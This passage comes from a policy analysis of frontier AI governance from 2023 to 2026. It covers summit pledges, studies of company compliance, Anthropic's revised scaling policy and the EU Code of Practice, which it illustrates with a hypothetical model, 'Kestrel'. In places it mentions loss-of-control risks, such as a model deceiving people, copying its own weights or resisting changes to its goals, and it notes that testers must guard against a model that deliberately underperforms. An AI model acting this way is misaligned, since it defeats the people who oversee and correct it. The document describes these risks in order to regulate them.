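However, each company set its own thresholds, with input "as appropriate" from the government of the country where it had its headquarters. It could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly, so a company near a threshold could move the threshold instead of stopping. Companies promised to publish how they carried out the commitments, except for information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive. They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models. Mistral was the only one of the sixteen companies with headquarters in the EU, so the commitments gave European authorities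 no particular role in checking OpenAI or Google.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Twenty-seven countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds could have fixed the weakness in the companies' own thresholds by preventing a company from choosing a limit to suit its next product. But governments brought no shared thresholds to the Paris summit nine months later.

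### The EU's AI Pact

The Commission created the AI Pact to encourage companies to follow parts of the AI Act before they had to. More than a hundred companies signed its pledges in September 2024, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple and Meta did not sign at the launch.

The three core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing the company's use of AI and working towards compliance with the Act, to identify which of its systems the Act was likely to treat as high-risk, and to improve its staff's understanding of AI. Companies were to report publicly on their progress a year later.

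The Pact may have helped firms prepare for the Act's rules on uses of AI, but it had little bearing on catastrophic risk. A bank that used AI to assess loans could sign the same core pledges as a laboratory that trained frontier models, and none required the laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities or delay a release.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "Safety" that the UK had used. At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Olson reported in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, that representatives of more than 100 countries attended and about 60 countries signed the final statement. She found that the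 statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with the safety measures of the earlier summits.

The United States and the UK refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", but the statement imposed no regulation, so his speech is weak evidence of why the US refused. Olson suspects that the US was worried about China, but she presents this as her own interpretation. The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and wanted it to say more about national security.

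Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, called such vague pledges a step backwards. In his view, the summit should have turned the promises from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The French organisers defended a wider agenda that covered jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million for public-interest projects. A wider agenda can bring in governments that have no frontier laboratory and little influence over one, but this one took attention from the Seoul commitments in the week the companies' frameworks were due.

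The deadline nevertheless had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025.

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China, the United States and the UK. The last two had not signed the declaration at the summit in France. The New Delhi declaration centred on access to AI and economic development. The initiatives it listed were voluntary, and it placed few demands on the companies with the most capable models. Several frontier companies promised separately to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. Such testing can reveal, for example, that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hindi or Swahili. The companies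 did not promise to withhold a model that failed such a test.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The simplest way to check the Seoul pledge is to count the companies that published a framework. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In late 2025, some nine months after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 of the 20 companies. Six others, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, had published none. The remaining two had published documents that did not fulfil the pledge. IBM's summarised its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's covered AI on devices.

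Wang and colleagues examined the White House commitments in more detail. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

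The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed about a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe development, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many of them got full marks because they made no models that generate either. They did much worse on protecting model weights, which matters more for catastrophic risk. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits its other results better, because none of the remaining five companies scored above two-thirds, which caps the average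 at about 21%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their adversarial testing covered every listed area of risk, and only they could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done without the pledge. Many already practised adversarial testing before July 2023, as WilmerHale noted at the time, so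 a high score does not prove that the pledge changed their conduct.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because these older fields have had decades to develop their standards. But a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, which suggests that most could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

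Many of the low marks reflect noncommittal wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although thresholds were the core of the Seoul commitments. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, outsiders have no standard for judging whether it has broken that promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Like the study of the White House commitments, this one relies on documents, so it could overrate a company that ignores its framework and underrate one that does more than it wrote down.

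The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received more than a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to catastrophic risk. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, four received a lower overall grade and only Meta a higher one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

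These grades involve more judgement than a yes-or-no score. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades also depend partly on disclosure, and the three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection is fair for safeguards that depend on how a customer uses a model, but it does not explain why Mistral had no published framework, because the developer alone decides whether to release the weights.

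Companies kept promises that took little effort more often than promises that could delay a product. There is less evidence on whether any company kept its promise to stop at a threshold it had set itself, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the company has reached it. In the clearest case, a company changed the promise before it had to act on it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

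Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to give serious help with making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have corresponding safeguards in place before going further, and would pause if it could not.

Many readers took this for an unconditional pledge, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that a footnote contained an exception. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

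On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause, mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company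 to achieve, citing a report by RAND, an American research institute, that found security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. It also said that governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to prioritize competitiveness.

The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitment, but made strong protection against theft by states a recommendation for the industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering models it used only internally if they posed significant additional risks. A new "roadmap" set public safety goals that the company said were not hard commitments.

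Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over all its competitors. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had good safeguards, and in that case it would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither condition covered a close race in which at least one competitor was careless, the situation Anthropic had given as its reason for the change.

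Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable after studying the details. They argue that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour, and note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. But they also think the change makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely and could give other companies an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Most of the new reporting relies on the company's assessment of itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised it four more times.

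Anthropic was thus free to drop its pledge to pause just as its models were becoming more dangerous. In the new policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

### What the pledges left behind

The voluntary efforts produced institutions and methods that outlasted individual promises. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own in the same week. Other countries followed, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. The institutes formed an international network, in which the AI Office represents the EU.

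In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. These tests took place months before the AI Act's duties for developers of frontier models began. But the institutes needed the companies' consent, and their governments could redirect them. In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

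The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The experts who write it review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, and they leave policy recommendations to governments. Officials from countries with very different policies can therefore start from the same account of the risks, though they may ignore it. Tegmark complained that the Paris summit had failed to address the concerns in the first edition.

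Company frameworks probably had the largest effect on law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months of its own, and that its policy pushed it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. California and New York later required frontier developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply one to the AI Office. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A framework full of phrases such as "may consider" would be hard to violate, so the effect of such a law depends partly on whether it also requires precise commitments.

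## 2024 to 2025: the Code of Practice

The AI Act gave providers of frontier models legal duties but little detail on how to carry them out. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of that detail. Companies had promised at Seoul to write safety frameworks, and the Code makes these frameworks a way of complying with the law.

Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

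### What signing changes

Article 56 requires a code to cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types and sources of systemic risk and how to assess and manage that risk. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

Companies that sign the Code get simpler supervision. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable and reduces paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They can still face enforcement, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's statement of objectives.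 A harmonised European standard would protect companies better because it carries a presumption of compliance.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that do not sign the Code should compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their methods. The Code therefore influences even companies that reject it, since the AI Office has no other detailed benchmark.

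Article 56 originally let the Commission strengthen a code's status by giving it "general validity", a term the Act did not define. At the least, general validity would have confirmed the code as an accepted way to comply throughout the EU. Because the code was voluntary, it was hard to read the term as also extending the code's terms to companies that had not signed.

The Commission never used this power for the 2025 Code, and the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), abolished it in July 2026. According to a recital in the regulation, codes have limited legal effect and approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate and keep monitoring how well it works.

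The Omnibus did not change the Commission's power to write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider. The Code's publication and approval removed the immediate reason to write them, but the Commission could arguably still do so if the AI Office later found that the Code had become inadequate.

### Ten months of drafting

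Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Nine of the thirteen were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

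Work on the Code began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts circulated drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025. The Act had set 2 May as the deadline for the final text, which the experts missed by about ten weeks. After publication, providers had 23 days before their duties began.

The list of risks changed most visibly. The first draft named six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and the experts treated automated AI research as a possible source of risk rather than a risk in itself. The final text kept the four compulsory risks and also requires signatories to follow a structured process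 for finding other systemic risks, and to consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes.

The first draft left companies largely free to decide when independent experts should assess a model. The third draft required an outside assessment before release, with exceptions. The final version kept this rule but narrowed the outside experts' task from assessing overall risk to evaluating the model.

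The public transparency requirements weakened during drafting. The first draft called for companies to publish their frameworks and reports with sensitive passages removed. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company can therefore argue that publication is unnecessary in its case, although the AI Office still receives the full documents.

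### Complaints from both sides

Civil-society groups complained that the largest AI companies had too much influence on the drafting. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, criticised the special workshops in which model providers could talk to the chairs. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and on large meetings where they could do little more than vote for each other's questions. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) openly mentions feedback from the "provider workshops". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested in March 2025, when the third draft made it optional to assess risks such as discrimination.

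The companies' better access does not prove that they got their way. The workshops had a practical purpose, because only the providers knew how their testing worked and what it would cost to change it. The final text also contains several measures that companies had opposed, above all external evaluation. The changes to public transparency fit the critics' account better, because secrecy mainly benefits the providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but considered the result the best framework of its kind.

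In an open letter on 3 July 2025, a week before the Code was published, more than 45 firms asked von der Leyen to postpone the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). They included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and Mistral. The firms called the rules for powerful models unclear and a threat to innovation, and argued that the delayed Code went beyond the law. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already called the Code unworkable. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that there would be no grace period and no pause.

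The companies' objections had merit on some details. The Act's recital on testing treats internal and independent external tests as alternatives, whereas the Code normally requires both. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines in days. But the Act also requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and someone has to decide what that means. Since signing is voluntary, a company that thinks the experts went too far can propose another method. The argument that the rules were unclear is also hard to reconcile with the demand for a weaker Code, because the Code made the rules more precise. Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed the letter and later signed the Code.

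### The safety framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter, which only providers of models with systemic risk need to follow. An imaginary model, Kestrel, shows how the commitments work together. Its developer has signed the Code and decides on 1 March 2027 to train Kestrel with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the Act's threshold.

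The developer must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it does so on that day, it has four weeks, until 12 April, to approve a safety framework. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days, by 19 April. The framework must in any case be in place at least two weeks before release.

The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible for them, and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable. It also has to include the company's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. METR (2025) published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the chapter, with placeholders for the parts a real company would have to fill in.

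The company tests the model lightly while training continues. It chooses the trigger points, which can depend on time, computation or stages of development. Kestrel's developer runs automated tests after every 5 × 10²⁴ operations, six times in all. If a test gives a worrying result, the company has to look more closely.

At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must hold the review earlier if there is good reason to doubt either, for instance after a near miss with a similar model. The company must record what it changed in each new version and why.

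### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The chapter specifies four systemic risks, and a signatory may not leave any of them out:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or increases the damage they can do. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
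- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Kestrel's developer might imagine a biology graduate who uses the model to plan the production of a known pathogen. The company then collects evidence such as past incidents and expert opinion, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

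The tests have to bring out what the model can really do. Testers must be at least as good at getting results from it as the people who might misuse it, and they have to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should normally have at least 20 business days for testing. This minimum is meant to counter commercial pressure, because a company that finishes training late may otherwise shorten testing to keep its release date.

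### Risk tiers and the decision to release

A company must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because testers may have missed something, the model may improve, and users may get round the safeguards.

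Kestrel's developer could measure biological risk by asking graduates to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. If 20% succeed with the internet alone, the company might set its second tier at 40% success with the model's help and its third at 70%. With a margin of five percentage points, it would treat the model as having reached the second tier once 35% succeed.

In September 2027 the finished model raises the success rate to 37%. At that rate, the framework requires the company to filter dangerous requests, restrict some biological functions to vetted laboratories, and then repeat the assessment. With the filters on, the rate falls to 21% even when testers try to get round them, and the company judges the risk acceptable.

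If the rate had stayed at 37%, the company could not have gone ahead. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. This commitment resembles the Seoul promise to stop, but signatories now make it to a supervisor with legal powers. Because the measure covers "use", it might also apply to some models that never reach the market, a question that became pressing in the summer of 2026.

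### Outside evaluators and the model report

Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The company may go without independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days would be a sufficient search, for example. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

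Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, which must not control their conclusions. They get the same kind of access as the internal team, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Without that version, they might learn only that the safeguards work, and not what the model could do if someone removed them.

After release, the company must also give enough independent researchers free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one. The company may not take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

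The company sums up its case in a model report. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, which for Kestrel is 15 November 2027. It contains:

- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
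- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- any available reports by the outside evaluators;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random examples let officials check the company's interpretation. If Kestrel refused to answer half the questions on a biology test, for instance, a low score might reflect the refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

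The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It can accept the full version up to 15 business days late, by 6 December in Kestrel's case, if it has received a shorter interim report and considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if something seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable.

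### Protecting the weights

A company must choose a security goal that names the attackers its defences should withstand. At minimum, these include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", but the minimum does not include states.

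The chapter lists defences such as a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, checks at least every six months on who has access, and background checks on staff. A company may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same purpose. The AI model also counts as a possible insider, so Kestrel's developer has to run the model in isolated environments that make it harder for it to copy its own weights elsewhere.

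A model is exempt from these security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. The release of a very capable open model could therefore exempt many closed ones.

### Reporting an incident

The deadlines run from the time when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

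| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Three of these deadlines match those in Article 73 of the Act for high-risk AI systems. The experts added the deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Article 3 does not list these breaches as serious incidents, and the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's. A company might therefore dispute whether it has to report stolen weights if no one has been harmed yet.

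On 7 February 2028 Kestrel's developer learns from the police that criminals bypassed its filters and used the model in an attack that permanently disabled a water utility's control systems. The developer must send an initial report to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities, by 9 February. The report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, the first by 8 March. If it resolves the incident on 20 March, its final report is due by 19 May and must analyse the root cause, including how the criminals defeated the filters.

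The attack also undermines the model report's argument that the safeguards would hold. The company therefore has to reassess the risk and, if it can no longer justify keeping the model on the market, restrict or withdraw it. The company would not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, but it may have to update its framework or its model report.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. By then, several small firms had left the list and a few others had joined.

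| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

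Most of the code's signatories do not build models with systemic risk, so fewer companies follow its safety chapter than signed the code. The signatures of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI matter most for catastrophic risk.

Google signed despite worrying that parts of the Act and the Code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the Code's other requirements harmful to innovation and its copyright rules overreach. It has to show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, though the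 promise of easier supervision put pressure on the others.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the signatories, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce lets the office regularly discuss the rules with most of the leading Western laboratories, though not with Meta.

### How much discretion companies keep

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. That fairly describes the process. A signatory has to assess all four risks, define measurable tiers, normally involve outsiders and explain its decision to the AI Office. It should also assign risk monitoring to an executive who is not responsible for research or products, or find another suitable arrangement. These requirements fill many of the gaps in the voluntary frameworks.

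Companies keep much more freedom over how much risk they accept. Kestrel's developer set its second tier at 40%. A rival could set that tier at 60%, release a model that scored 50% without adding safeguards, and still claim to follow the Code. Each company also chooses its tests, its safety margin and the safeguards for each tier. It can revise a tier that its next model is about to reach if it explains the change to the AI Office.

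The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, whereas the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 does. But a company may consider other models on the market when it analyses a risk, so it could try to argue that its own model adds little danger because a rival's offers the same help. This argument is reasonable for a weak model when a stronger one is freely available, but companies racing to release equally dangerous models could each use it to justify their next release.

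The AI Office can challenge tiers it considers too lax, because the binding duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from Article 55, not the company's framework. But it has limited opportunity to do so before a model is released. A new signatory could approve its framework two weeks before release and send it a week later, which would leave officials about a week to read it. They might not see the test results until the day of release or later.

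Comparison between companies is probably the best check. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several of the Code's measures with leading developers' public frameworks. It covered eight companies but listed frameworks from only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The AI Office can make the same comparison using the signatories' unredacted documents. If one company's tiers were much more permissive than its rivals', officials could use the stricter frameworks as evidence of the state of the art. That would not help if all the leading companies relaxed their tiers at around the same time.

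## 2025 to August 2026: simplification and the start of enforcement

The Code of Practice left companies wide discretion, so much depended on whether the AI Office could challenge their choices. Until 2 August 2026 it could ask companies questions, but it could not compel answers, test a model without the company's consent or impose fines. In the months before that date, the EU was also amending other parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, said that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (The Brussels Times, 2026). The pause applied to the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The duties for frontier models stayed in force, and the Commission could still begin enforcing them on 2 August.

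### What the Omnibus postponed

Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply six days later, on 2 August.

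| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
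| Ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | New rule | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance of models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the delay by citing late technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. These problems affected frontier models less because the Code had supplied the detail since July 2025 and the AI Office, their supervisor, already existed. The Omnibus therefore did not change Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic risk and set providers' duties, Articles 88 to 94 on supervision,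 or Article 101 on fines.

The delay still has some bearing on large-scale harm, because the postponed rules cover AI used as a safety component in water, gas and electricity supply, where a failure could affect millions of people. Some of these systems may never have to comply. A high-risk system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and selling a single unit in time makes later units of the same model exempt on the same terms. A company that launches a control system for power stations in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

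### More supervision in Brussels

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the product people use. A chatbot is a system, and the language model that produces its answers is a general-purpose model. Under Article 88, the Commission already had sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many of the systems too.

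The AI Office now supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model inside it. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Before the change, a group could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, and a national authority might have had to supervise the chatbot while the AI Office supervised the model. The new arrangement suits AI agents in particular, because their behaviour depends on both the model and the tools and permissions around it.

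Under the Omnibus, national authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system, including those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. If a frontier developer built a tool to run a power grid, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool.

The AI Office received stronger powers to investigate the systems in its charge than it has for models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. The articles on models do not provide for inspections of premises or daily penalties.

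This is odd, since the Act attributes the gravest risks to models. The powers over systems can help fill the gap when an incident involves a product as well as the model inside it. But until December 2027 they will mainly be used to enforce the bans and transparency rules, because most duties for high-risk systems do not apply before then.

### A year of duties without penalties

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". In these talks, providers explain how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and officials press them to do better. The Commission describes the dialogues as its first tool of choice and said they would continue, and if anything intensify, after August 2026.

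The limits of this approach showed in spring 2026. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*. He did not answer directly when asked whether the Commission had requested access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly, and concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering access.

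That was a fair description of the law in May. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models the Act covers and fine providers that refuse.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. Models released since then have had to comply from their first day on the market. Leading developers replace their best models within months, so few frontier models qualify for the extension. It may matter more for older open models, because people can keep running and modifying downloaded copies for years.

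### From an alert to withdrawal

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models form a rough sequence, illustrated here with Kestrel, the imaginary model whose developer signed the Code. Suppose that in June 2028 a member of the scientific panel finds a way around Kestrel's filters that lets a user obtain the missing steps for producing a pathogen.

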